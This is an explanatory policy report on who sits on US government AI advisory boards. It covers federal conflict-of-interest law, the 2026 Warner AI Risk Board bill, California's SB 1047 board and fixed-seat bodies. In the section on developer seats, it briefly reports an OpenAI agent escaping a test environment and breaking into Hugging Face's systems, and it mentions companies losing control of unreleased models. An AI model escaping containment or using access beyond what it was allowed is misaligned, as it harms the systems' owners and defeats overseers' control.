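# Who Sits on Government AI Advisory Boards: Independent Experts, Developer Staff and Evaluation Specialists

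## How advisory boards work and what counts as a conflict of interest

An advisory board is a group of people, mostly from outside government, who give officials nonbinding advice. Governments set up these boards because agencies rarely employ enough specialists to judge every technical question they face. About 1,000 boards advised the US executive branch in 2024, according to the General Services Administration's *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes*.

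The advice is not binding, but officials cannot always ignore it without explanation. Under the U.S. Code's title on *Government Organization and Employees*, when a presidential advisory committee publishes a report, the President has one year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. Congress has also treated giving advice as a use of public power in itself. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute, the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, lists "the rendering of advice" alongside decision and approval.

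A government that wants advice on AI can draw on three kinds of outside expert. Developer-affiliated experts work for, contract with or own shares in a company that builds AI models. They know how companies train their newest models, what the unreleased ones can do, and how much engineering work a proposed rule would create. Independent experts, many of them academics, have no such ties. They are more likely to know the research that companies do not fund and the effects of AI on people who do not build it, and they can criticise a developer without risking a salary. Evaluation specialists design and run tests of what models can do and how they behave, so they know how much a test result proves. This third category is based on skill, so a specialist may work for a developer, sell tests to one, or have no dealings with any.

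Suppose a federal agency wants to appoint an engineer to an advisory board, and she works for an AI developer and owns $20,000 of its publicly traded shares. Under US rules, whether she may take part in a discussion depends partly on the subject and partly on a choice the agency makes when it appoints her.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a 1972 law, governs most federal advisory boards. The General Services Administration, which oversees their management, writes the detailed rules. It rewrote them in December 2025, and the current text appears in its *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025).

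A board may not meet until its agency has filed a charter stating the board's purpose, duties, expected cost and approximate size, and the expertise its members need. Copies go to the relevant committees of Congress and to the Library of Congress. The board expires after two years unless it is renewed or a statute sets a different lifespan.

Each board also has a designated federal officer, a government employee who calls or approves every meeting, attends all of it, and may adjourn it in the public interest. The officer also approves the agenda, except on presidential committees. Members therefore have much less control over which questions they discuss than over what they recommend.

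Meetings are open to the public by default. The agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least seven days ahead, and anyone may submit a written statement. To close a meeting, the agency head must give written reasons and cite an exemption in the Government in the Sunshine Act, the federal open-meetings law. The board must keep detailed minutes, which its chair certifies within 90 days.

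A subcommittee that reports only to its parent board is generally exempt from these requirements. So is a roundtable or listening session where officials collect individual opinions without seeking a joint recommendation. An agency can therefore learn a good deal from developers without giving any of them a seat on the board.

Under FACA, as set out in the U.S. Code, a board must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. Its advice must also not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". The law sets no quotas and doesn't define balance. Under the General Services Administration's rule, agencies should consider which groups the advice could affect, and a technical board should include people with relevant qualifications. An agency that sets up a board at its own discretion must also write down its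 criteria for choosing members. The previous version of the rule was stricter and required agencies to submit a "membership balance plan", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

Plaintiffs have sued over what fair balance requires, but the wording gives the appointing official wide discretion and does not guarantee a seat to an independent expert or an evaluation specialist. Unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, whoever appointed the members can also remove them at will, so a board that starts out balanced may not stay balanced.

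### Two ways to appoint the same engineer

The agency can appoint the engineer as a special government employee or as a representative member. A special government employee is an outside expert who works for the government, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The Office of Government Ethics, which supervises ethics rules across the executive branch, explains the difference in an archived page titled *Advisory Committee Members*. Special government employees exercise their own best judgment on the government's behalf and should be free from conflicts of interest. Representatives supply the views of an outside group, such as an industry or a labour union, and the office expects them to "represent a particular bias".

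Many federal ethics laws bind special government employees but not representatives, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Appointment to Advisory Committee as "Representative" versus SGE* (2003). If the engineer joins as a representative of AI developers, the criminal conflict statute does not apply, so she can keep her shares and help draft advice on rules for her own employer. If she joins as a special government employee, the same conduct could be a crime.

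The member with the declared loyalty has lighter obligations, on the reasoning that everyone knows whom she speaks for and can discount her views accordingly, while other members put the opposing case. That works only if the label is accurate. If an agency appoints an expert as a representative and then presents her advice as neutral, the looser rules apply without the openness about her loyalty that is meant to justify them.

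By 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported that some agencies were appointing "representatives" of technical fields such as biology and toxicology. The Office of Government Ethics replied that the agencies had misread its guidance. It said that a representative speaks for a group with a stake in the matter, which a scientific discipline is not. By the same logic, an agency could appoint someone to represent AI developers, or companies that sell model tests, but not to represent the field of AI evaluation. If the agency wants an evaluation specialist for her expertise, it should appoint her as a special government employee.

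### What the criminal statute forbids

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code applies to special government employees as well as full-time officials. It bars them from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) adds that the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on that interest. This requires a close causal link and a real, not speculative, chance of gain or loss. The amount of the gain or loss does not matter at this stage.

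The statute also attributes other people's interests to the member. These are the interests of:

- her spouse and minor children;
- her general partner in a business;
- any organisation that she serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee;
- anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job or has an arrangement for one.

The engineer thus has two interests, her own shares and her employer's finances, and selling the shares would remove only the first. The last item on the list can affect independent experts too. A professor with no industry ties acquires a developer's interests when she starts negotiating for a job there. The Code of Federal Regulations requires her to withdraw from matters that would affect the company while she is seeking work with it.

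Whether a board member has a conflict of interest depends partly on whether the work is a "particular matter", meaning deliberation, decisions or action focused on specific persons or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". The regulation explains the limits mostly by example. A rule for meat-packing plants is a particular matter, but a workplace safety rule for all employers is not, because it concerns a large and diverse group. A proposal for broad health care reform is also too general, but a section of the same bill that caps drug prices is a particular matter. In a handout, the Office of Government Ethics counts safety standards for trucking as a particular matter even though they are probably motivated by concern for the general public. Safety standards for AI developers would presumably count too.

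Some particular matters, such as a contract, an application or an investigation, involve specific parties. Others are "of general applicability", meaning they concern a whole class, such as an industry, without singling out a company. The difference matters to board members because a special exemption covers their outside jobs in matters of general applicability. In the regulation's example, a chemist at a drug company developing an AIDS vaccine may help write standards for AIDS vaccine trials, because the standards affect the employer only as one member of a class.

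That exemption does not cover stock; the regulation sets separate dollar limits for it. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to the engineer as a special government employee.

| Subject before the board | Her job | Her $20,000 of shares | May she take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national economic growth (too broad to be a particular matter) | No restriction | No restriction | Yes |
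| Testing standards for all developers of large models (general applicability) | Exempt | Exempt up to $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all affected companies | Yes |
| A rival's bid to supply a model to an agency (specific parties, her employer not among them) | Not exempt | Exempt up to $25,000 | No, if the outcome would directly and predictably affect her employer |
| Her employer's own bid (specific parties) | Not exempt | Exempt up to $15,000 | No |

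As a representative member, she could take part in all four. The dollar limits come from the 2009 printing of the regulation. A list of rulemaking notices from the Office of Government Ethics shows no change to these exemptions between February 2023 and March 2026.

Small changes in the facts would change the result in the second row. If the share price rose and her holding reached $30,000, she would have to withdraw, sell the excess or get permission to continue. If her employer were a private company, she could not use the limits, because they apply to company shares only if the shares are publicly traded. If she were a consultant to the developer, she would lose the exemption for her job, which requires a true employment relationship, according to *Exception for Particular Matter of General Applicability*, a Department of Health and Human Services training page for special government employees.

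AI raises a further difficulty because few companies build the most capable models. The exemption for a member's job does not apply if the matter has a "special or distinct effect" on her employer. A similar exemption, for academics on leave from a university, uses the same test. In an example for that exemption, the Code of Federal Regulations treats a grant programme that only two or three universities could realistically win as having a distinct effect on each of them. A standard that in practice applied to only two or three developers could well have a distinct effect on each of them too, even if it named none. The exemption would then not cover members who work for those developers.

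### Waivers, recusal, disclosure and look-back periods

A member with a conflict can still take part if the agency grants a waiver, and two kinds under Section 208 are relevant here. The agency can grant a waiver under paragraph (b)(1) if it finds that the member's interest is not substantial enough to affect the integrity of their work. Paragraph (b)(3) applies only to special government employees on FACA boards. The agency must certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* explains.

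One test for a waiver concerns the size of the interest, while the other allows an agency to accept a large interest if the expertise is scarce enough. An agency seeking advice on the most advanced models could easily argue that the expertise is scarce, since the people who know those models best tend to work for the companies that build them. The agency may therefore have the strongest case for a waiver when the conflict is most serious.

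Recusal means staying out of a discussion or vote because of a conflict. Agencies often combine it with a waiver, so that the member may discuss general policy but must withdraw when a specific company's business comes up. The Office of Government Ethics page *18 U.S.C. § 208* describes this practice. The engineer might receive a waiver to work on testing standards and recuse herself from any review of her employer's models. Recusal can leave little record, because the member need not put it in writing unless an ethics agreement, an agency rule or an official requires it.

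Disclosure means reporting one's interests, either confidentially to ethics officials or publicly. The executive branch has a form for each. Disclosure lets others detect a conflict but does not remove it, so an engineer whose shares require her to withdraw must do so whether or not she has disclosed them.

Under the regulation, selling the shares immediately removes the conflict they create, so the seller is no longer barred from the matter. Section 208 covers present interests and future jobs. If the engineer sold her stock, left for a university, and kept no pension, deferred pay or promise of a job from the developer, the statute would not keep her off the board the following week. Some other rules also cover past ties through a look-back period, a length of time before appointment during which a member must not have had a forbidden tie. Under a two-year look-back on employment by a developer,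 she would have to wait two years after leaving.

### Appearances and bias

A conflict of interest here means a financial or employment interest that a member's advice could help or harm. The appearance of a conflict is a separate matter, which under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* (2014) depends on whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the employee's impartiality. In one of the regulation's examples, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency has to check whether a former employer complies with hazardous waste rules. The company will owe the engineer a fixed pension of $500 a month from age 62, and nothing suggests that the inspection could affect its ability to pay. The engineer has no financial conflict under section 208, but should still consider whether a reasonable person would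 doubt the inspection's impartiality. The AI engineer who has just moved to a university would face a similar question if the board reviewed her old employer's model.

A statutory waiver also resolves this concern legally, though the public may still have doubts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, granting a waiver counts as a finding that the government's interest in the person's participation outweighs the concern.

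Bias is a settled view or loyalty that may affect a member's advice without any financial interest. One professor may have argued for years that governments should halt the training of more powerful models, and another that AI needs no special regulation. Neither view is a financial interest that would require divestment, recusal or a waiver under section 208. The statute also does not cover every professional interest. In another of the regulation's examples, an arthritis specialist is allowed to help review a new arthritis drug that the specialist would prescribe, because approval would not make the practice more profitable.

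Federal law deals with bias mainly by requiring that the board as a whole be fairly balanced, so the official who appoints the members decides which views need balancing. Congress can narrow this discretion by specifying in statute what kinds of members a board must have, as a 2026 Senate bill on AI would do.

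## The 2026 US Senate bill that calls for all three kinds of expert

On July 21, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) mentions independent experts, developer-affiliated experts and evaluation specialists in its clause on who may sit on the board.

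The bill is still before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026). FYI's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill was introduced. In July, the law firm King & Spalding wrote in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. If it doesn't pass by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, a senator would have to reintroduce it.

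Warner has since turned to another bill. On September 24 he and Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require companies to test new models before releasing them (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Five days later Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Wider talks between the parties had also stalled by then (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

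### What the board would do

The Secretary of Commerce would have 90 days from enactment to set up the board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The board's first duty would be to develop a process for technical evaluations to determine which capabilities amount to "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

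The bill's definition of a frontier AI model uses almost the same words. A company offering such a model would have to register it with NIST. At least 21 days before release, it would also have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that failed to give the NSA access would have seven days to withdraw the model and comply before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

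King & Spalding read the definition and the duty together and concluded that the board's evaluations would be used to decide which models the bill covers. The bill does not make the board's conclusions binding, and it leaves enforcement to NIST and the Attorney General. But it sets no numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power, so officials would probably rely heavily on the board's work.

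Suppose the board decided that a model performs at a high level if it can break into a small simulated company network without help. Several companies might then have to hand over their next models. If the board instead required success against a large network with active defenders, fewer companies would have to. Every company with a model close to the threshold would have a stake in where the board sets it.

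The board's second duty would be to develop best practices for developers, including standard formats for model cards (the documents in which developers publish technical details of their systems), cybersecurity recommendations, and ways to assess the risk posed by a company's own staff. The board would also recommend how much money and other resources developers should put into safety and security research. It would have to revisit all this work periodically.

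### Who would choose the members

Five officials would each select one or more members: the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary of the Treasury, and the directors of NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The bill does not require these members to be government employees, although the heading of its next paragraph, "Nongovernmental experts", implies that they would be.

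The Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the outside experts, choosing "from among individuals who" fit four descriptions:

- leading technical experts not affiliated with a developer or provider of AI systems;
- leading technical experts who are affiliated with one;
- people with expertise in developing evaluations to test AI models;
- people with other knowledge or expertise that the Secretary thinks would help the board.

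Members would serve terms of up to three years and could serve a second term. They would elect a chair by majority vote to serve for no more than two years. The chair would approve meeting agendas in consultation with the designated federal officer. On most boards that officer approves the agendas, so these members would have more control than usual over which questions they discuss.

The Secretary would sponsor every member for a Top Secret clearance. Members would lose their seats if they failed to get one or if the Secretary restricted their access to classified information. The bill gives no criteria for restricting access, so a Secretary could use this power to remove an unwelcome member. The clearance rule would also narrow the pool of candidates, because clearances normally go only to US citizens and many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens.

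The Secretary could close a meeting to discuss classified information, threat information, sensitive cybersecurity vulnerabilities, proprietary business information, or anything else exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The bill overrides FACA's open-meetings section to allow this. The public might therefore never hear the discussions in which a developer's employee had the most at stake, and that employee might hear a rival's trade secrets. The bill also creates a pilot programme for sharing intelligence with AI companies and bars choosing its participants in a way that gives one company a competitive advantage, but it sets no equivalent rule for the board.

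### Two rosters that fit the same clause

The composition clause sets no numbers and leaves open whether the Secretary must fill every category. It joins the four descriptions with "and", but they must describe different people, because nobody can be both affiliated and unaffiliated. The phrase "from among" suggests that the Secretary may pick freely from a pool, but the rule on vacancies refers to a departing member's "stakeholder category", which suggests that the drafters expected each category to have members. Warner's public statements do not resolve the question. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) and his floor speech, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), both describe the bill without mentioning the board.

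Even if the Secretary had to fill all four categories, one member in each would be enough. The two rosters below are invented, and each lists nine outside experts.

| | Roster A | Roster B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of AI developers | 7, one of whom designs her company's model tests | 1 |
| Technical experts with no ties to a developer | 1 | 7, one of whom designs model tests at a nonprofit |
| Others chosen for useful knowledge | 1 retired emergency-management official | 1 retired emergency-management official |

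Both rosters contain at least one person who fits each description. On Roster A, the only evaluation specialist works for a developer, which the clause allows. If each of the five officials picked one member, the full board would have 14 seats. Developer employees would hold seven seats under Roster A and one under Roster B.

FACA's loosely worded requirement of fair balance would give critics of either roster an argument, but not one they could count on winning.

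The bill also does not define "affiliated". The word clearly covers an employee, but less clearly a professor whose laboratory uses free computing time from a developer, a consultant who finished a contract last month, or a former engineer who still holds shares. The bill has no look-back period, so the Secretary could appoint someone as an independent expert the day after they left a developer. The Secretary could therefore make Roster A look more balanced by changing how its members are classified.

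"Developer or provider" is also broad, because it covers AI systems of any kind. A bank that builds its own fraud-detection software might be a developer, and so might a university that releases a language model, in which case its whole faculty could count as affiliated. The Secretary could meet the second description with an engineer from a company that has never built a large model. The bill defines frontier models earlier but doesn't use the term here, so even a guaranteed developer seat might not go to someone who knows the most advanced systems.

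### How sitting members could preserve Roster A

The Secretary would choose the first outside experts, but the board would write the procedure for replacing them. If a member left before the end of a term, the chair would nominate a successor from the same category, "to the extent practicable", and a majority of the members would have to approve. If a developer's engineer resigned from Roster A, the chair would normally nominate another developer employee, which would keep the number of developer employees at seven even if nobody on the board was trying to favour the industry.

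The same rule could also give the developer employees control over who fills the independent seat. If the independent expert on Roster A resigned, 13 members would remain, and seven of them would work for developers. Those seven could approve or reject any nominee without any other member's vote. They would still be expected to accept an independent expert, but they could hold out for one who tended to agree with them.

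The bill is vaguer about replacing members whose terms expire. It requires "a vote" at least 90 days before a term ends but does not specify who nominates candidates or whether a successor must come from the same category. Departing members would still be on the board at that point, and nothing in the bill stops them from voting on their own successors. If the Secretary appointed all seven developer employees on the same day for the same term, all seven could vote on their replacements.

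These employees would not necessarily vote together, since their companies compete and often disagree about policy. In July 2026, for example, more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging the administration to preserve access to models that anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But developers would have more reason to agree on a question such as whether the government should get access to more of their models before release.

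The replacement rules would protect Roster B just as well. The Secretary who made the first appointments could shape the board long after leaving office. A later Secretary might be able to add members, since the bill sets no maximum, or remove some by restricting their access to classified information, but the board would choose the replacement for anyone removed. The bill also leaves unclear whether the Secretary must formally appoint the person the board approves.

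### What the conflict clause would forbid

The board would write and enforce its own conflict-of-interest policy, within limits set by the bill. Members would have a "fiduciary responsibility" to the board, meaning they would have to put its interests first. They would have to report conflicts, including apparent ones, and publicly disclose all relevant financial and employment relationships. They could not take part in deliberations or votes from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". The board would have to remove anyone who broke the policy.

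Public disclosure is a strength because outsiders could spot a conflict that the board had ignored. The bill's ban on taking part is narrower than the one in section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute. The bill covers only material benefits, not losses, and doesn't mention the interests of a member's spouse or of a company with which the member is negotiating for a job.

The test would be hard to apply to the board's central task, such as choosing between the small simulated network and the large defended one. An engineer on the board might work for a company whose model can break into the first but not the second. If the board chose the small network, her employer would have to give the NSA its model and wait at least 21 days before releasing it. That is a burden, so the ban would not seem to apply. If the board chose the large network, her employer would avoid that burden, which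 is arguably a material benefit. But she would have to decide whether to withdraw before the discussion began, without knowing which network the board would choose.

The board could settle this in its written policy by choosing between at least two plausible readings. If escaping a regulatory burden counts as a benefit, the engineer would have to stay out, as would board members from every other company with a model near the threshold. Developer employees would then miss much of the work the Secretary appointed them to do. If only an advantage over competitors counts, a threshold that affected every developer equally would create no conflict for any of them, even if it saved each one millions of dollars.

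A court might well prefer the second reading, because the first would make the developer seats nearly useless. The word "directly" also supports it, since NIST and the Attorney General would have to act before a company paid any fine. Even on this reading, a threshold set just above one company's best model and just below a rival's would probably create a conflict of interest. Members would need to know quite a lot about unreleased models to recognise the conflict, and the people with that knowledge would be the ones who had it.

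Under Roster A, developer employees would also make up half the board that wrote this policy. The bill does not specify whether the clause would apply to that vote.

Independent experts and evaluation specialists could also have conflicts of interest. An evaluation specialist whose company sells tests to developers would benefit directly if the board adopted those tests as its standard, which could be a clearer conflict than the engineer's. A professor whose laboratory depends on grants from developers might benefit less directly if the board recommended that developers spend more on safety research.

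### The outside members' ethics status

The bill also does not specify whether the outside experts would be special government employees, who must follow section 208, or representative members, who do not have to. Commerce would have to decide which they are when it appointed them.

The independent experts and evaluation specialists would fit the status of special government employees, because the Secretary would choose them for their own expertise. The developer employees are harder to classify. The bill describes them as "leading technical experts" and gives them a duty to the board, both of which suggest the same status. But it also calls the groups stakeholder categories, which sounds more like representation. A member who openly speaks for AI developers would struggle to put the board's interests first.

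If developer staff were special government employees, section 208 would apply to them even if the board wrote a lenient policy, and some would need waivers before they could discuss the network test. If they were representative members, only the board's policy would apply to them.

### A commission that names fields of expertise

Two days after Warner introduced his bill, Cruz and Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, introduced the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026). It would create a 17-member Commission on Human Dignity to advise the government on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. The commission would report every year and could not issue regulations. Its budget would be $2 million a year for five years.

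Its composition clause, by contrast, requires members to have shown "expertise and integrity" in philosophy, ethics, civil rights, religion, social sciences, science, technology, medicine or law. The bill does not require an expert from every field or mention ties to developers. An engineer at an AI company could qualify as an expert in technology, but no seat is reserved for one. The bill divides the power to appoint members but does not allocate seats by kind of expert.

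| | Artificial Intelligence Risk Board | Commission on Human Dignity |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least five members picked by officials, plus an unspecified number of outside experts | 17 |
| Who picks outside experts | The Secretary of Commerce | The President picks 5; Senate leaders, House leaders and two congressional committees account for 4 each |
| Developer employees | One of four groups listed | No mention |
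| Who fills vacancies | The board, under its own procedure | Whoever made the original appointment |
| Grounds for removal | Breaking the conflict policy, or having no access to classified information | "For cause" |
| Conflict policy | Written by the board, with the limits described above | Written by the commission, and consistent with federal ethics laws and congressional ethics rules |

The office that made an appointment would also fill any vacancy in that seat, so the commission's membership could change as new people won office. Sitting members would have no say in who replaced them. But politicians would make the appointments, and Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, warned in States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) that the commission could still end up "fairly partisan". Republicans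 held the White House and both chambers of Congress when Cruz and Warnock introduced the bill, so they would have controlled 11 of the 17 appointments and Democrats the other six.

### Whether developer employees should have seats

Vardit Ravitsky, president of the Hastings Center for Bioethics, a nonpartisan think tank, supports the Cruz–Warnock commission but wants it to include AI developers and other people from the private sector. AI is changing so quickly, she told States Newsroom, that without members who understand the technology "the conversation is very limited".

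That argument does not by itself require developer employees, since many independent researchers also understand how AI models work. The case for including them is stronger when the important facts are inside a company. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in to its systems without yet knowing who was responsible. The intruder was an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test environment, using two models, one of them an unreleased prototype. OpenAI announced its responsibility five days later, according to Lau and colleagues. An outside expert could have analysed the break-in, but would have had trouble assessing a prototype that only OpenAI could use. Warner's board would need to judge capabilities like these before most outsiders had seen them.

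Developer employees could also tell the board whether its recommendations were practical. This would matter for Warner's bill because much of its effect depends on companies' cooperation. Companies would have to give the NSA access to their models, but as King & Spalding noted, they would not have to fix the problems the agency found. They might be more willing to follow advice that respected industry engineers had helped to write.

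Excluding developers from a board would not end their influence. Lau and colleagues wrote that the White House reportedly shared draft AI standards with the leading companies in July 2026 and asked for their comments, while the public had still not seen a draft at the end of the month. A board member would at least have to disclose their employer and financial ties. Employees also don't all share their company's views. In July, more than 1,100 people at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition asking the US government to back work on ways to slow automated AI development if necessary.

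The main argument against these seats is that developers should not help decide which of their own products the government examines. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The letter was about who should set binding standards and did not discuss advisory boards, where a minority seat is a much smaller role than setting standards. The objection still has some force against Warner's board, because its evaluations could help determine which companies must comply with the law.

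The coalition also complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. This weakens the case for appointing developer staff for their inside knowledge. Employees usually owe their company confidentiality, and the bill would not require board members to reveal what they know. A developer could therefore gain a vote without telling the board anything it could not have learned elsewhere.

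A board can also get that information by inviting developers to give evidence and then discussing it without them. Members of a House caucus on AI safety, launched in November 2026, plan to have developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Warner's bill would also make the government less dependent on what companies choose to tell it, because the NSA would receive the models themselves and qualified independent researchers could test them in a secure environment before release. The NSA could restrict what the researchers published.

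There is therefore a stronger case for hearing from developer employees than for letting them vote, especially on the threshold that decides which models the bill covers. They may know things about a new model that nobody else does, but they can explain those things without voting. Warner's bill would give the outside experts the same vote whether or not they worked for a developer.

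## Laws that name each seat or fix the proportions

Warner's bill lists kinds of experts but leaves the numbers to the Secretary of Commerce. US legislators have written stricter membership rules for other bodies, including an AI body in California.

| Body | Members | Rule on who sits | Most seats that current industry employees could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Frontier Models (California, vetoed in 2024) | 9 | Seven seats tied to a background or field, two open | None from regulated companies, if a salary counts as a financial interest |
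| Federal pipeline safety committees | 15 each | Five from government, five from industry, five from the public | 5 |
| Medicare Payment Advisory Commission | 17 | Care providers may not be a majority | 8 for care providers, with no separate limit for other health companies |
| Chronic Hazard Advisory Panel | 7 | The National Academy of Sciences nominates; no pay from consumer-product companies | None from companies that make or sell consumer products |

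### California's Board of Frontier Models

Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill did not initially include a board. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes a version in which a new Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology would have overseen developers.

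In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed placing that division under a board of five. The committee noted in its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that Wiener had agreed to keep working on the board's structure. In August he dropped the division, moved its main duties to the state's Government Operations Agency and enlarged the board to nine. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, said the four extra seats brought in more expertise on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

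The table compares the July text, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, with the final one, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*.

| Seat | July 2024 | Final text | Who would appoint under the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the open-source community | 1 | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Member of the AI industry | 1 | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0 | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
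| Expert in AI safety | 0 | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Expert in cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | 0 | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Academics (with expertise in AI, in the final text) | 1 | 2 | Speaker of the Assembly |
| No stated qualification | 2 | 2 | Senate Rules Committee |

Under the July version, the Governor would have chosen the academic, and the Speaker would have filled one of the two open seats. No version reserved a seat for an evaluation specialist, although one could have qualified as the expert in AI safety.

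The Government Operations Agency was to issue regulations every year on how much computing power brought a model under the law and on how auditors should check developers' compliance. The board would have done more than advise, because these regulations could not take effect until it approved them.

The final text barred every member from having a "financial interest in an entity that is subject to regulation by the board", at appointment and during the term. The July version had no such rule in its section on the board. Legislators probably added it in the last round of amendments, on August 22. The marked-up text in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows that they renumbered the seats then to make room for a list of criteria for members.

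That made the AI-industry seat hard to fill. The section does not define "financial interest", but the term most obviously includes a salary, and California's general conflict law, the Political Reform Act, treats an official's employer as a source of conflict. If a salary counts, nobody who worked for a company with a covered model could have taken the seat.

The Governor could still have chosen someone from a smaller company. The bill initially covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, with lower thresholds for modifying a model it already covered. Most AI companies would not have been covered. Because the bill had no look-back period, a former executive of a large developer could also have served once she had ended her financial ties to it.

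The industry seat might therefore have gone to someone without current knowledge of the most advanced models, as under Warner's bill. A former executive would have that knowledge at first, but it would soon be out of date.

The bar could also have missed a serious conflict of interest. Suppose the industry member's company had spent $150 million training a model with slightly less computing power than the threshold. The law would not cover the company, so its employee could sit on the board. Each year she would vote on regulations that might lower the threshold. A lower threshold could cost her employer money and disqualify her from the board, but the bill had no separate rule requiring her to recuse herself. The final text did require members to be free of "direct and indirect external influence", which might have given critics grounds to object.

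Because the bar applied to all nine members, it would have limited the other seats too. An engineer who worked on openly released models at a large developer could not have taken the open-source seat, and an academic with shares in a regulated company would have had to sell them. An employee of an auditing firm might also have been ineligible, since the board would have approved the rules for auditors.

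Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, so nobody tested these readings. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions the board when describing the bill, but Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, creates no such board. The Department of Technology will instead review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the Legislature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Outside experts can advise the department but have no vote on which companies the law covers.

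SB 53 does fix the seats on a different body, a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 1047 would have had its 14 members "selected from among" several groups, much like Warner's bill, with no number for any group. SB 53 has the same total but gives each group a number:

- four representatives of universities, other research institutions and national laboratories;
- three representatives of labour organisations;
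- three representatives of groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates;
- four experts in technology and AI.

The Secretary of Government Operations appoints the academics and technology experts, the Speaker appoints the labour members, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints the ethicists and advocates. The committee's summary mentions no bar on financial ties, so the Secretary may be able to give all four technology seats to developer employees. Those employees would still hold fewer than a third of the seats, whereas SB 1047's wording set no such limit. The consortium depends on the Legislature appropriating money for it.

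### The pipeline committees

Two federal committees review proposed safety standards for pipelines, one for gas and the other for hazardous liquids such as oil. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code gives each committee 15 members, all appointed by the Secretary of Transportation. Five come from federal and state government, five from the industry and five from the general public.

At least three of the industry members must currently be operating pipelines, so the Secretary cannot fill the industry seats entirely with lawyers and lobbyists. SB 1047 had no comparable requirement for its AI-industry seat. None of the public members may have a "significant financial interest" in the pipeline, petroleum or gas industry, and at least one must have no financial interest in it at all.

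When every seat is filled, a majority is eight votes, so the industry members need at least three votes from government or public members to win. The public members also need at least three votes from outside their group.

Until 1996 each committee had four industry members and six public ones. A law passed that year moved one seat from the public to the industry and ended members' daily pay, leaving them only their expenses. Losing the pay probably affects public members more, since a pipeline company can treat committee work as part of an executive's job. In 2002 Congress barred all five public members from having significant financial interests in the industry. Before that, only one of them had to be free of financial ties, so the other four could have held large investments in pipeline companies.

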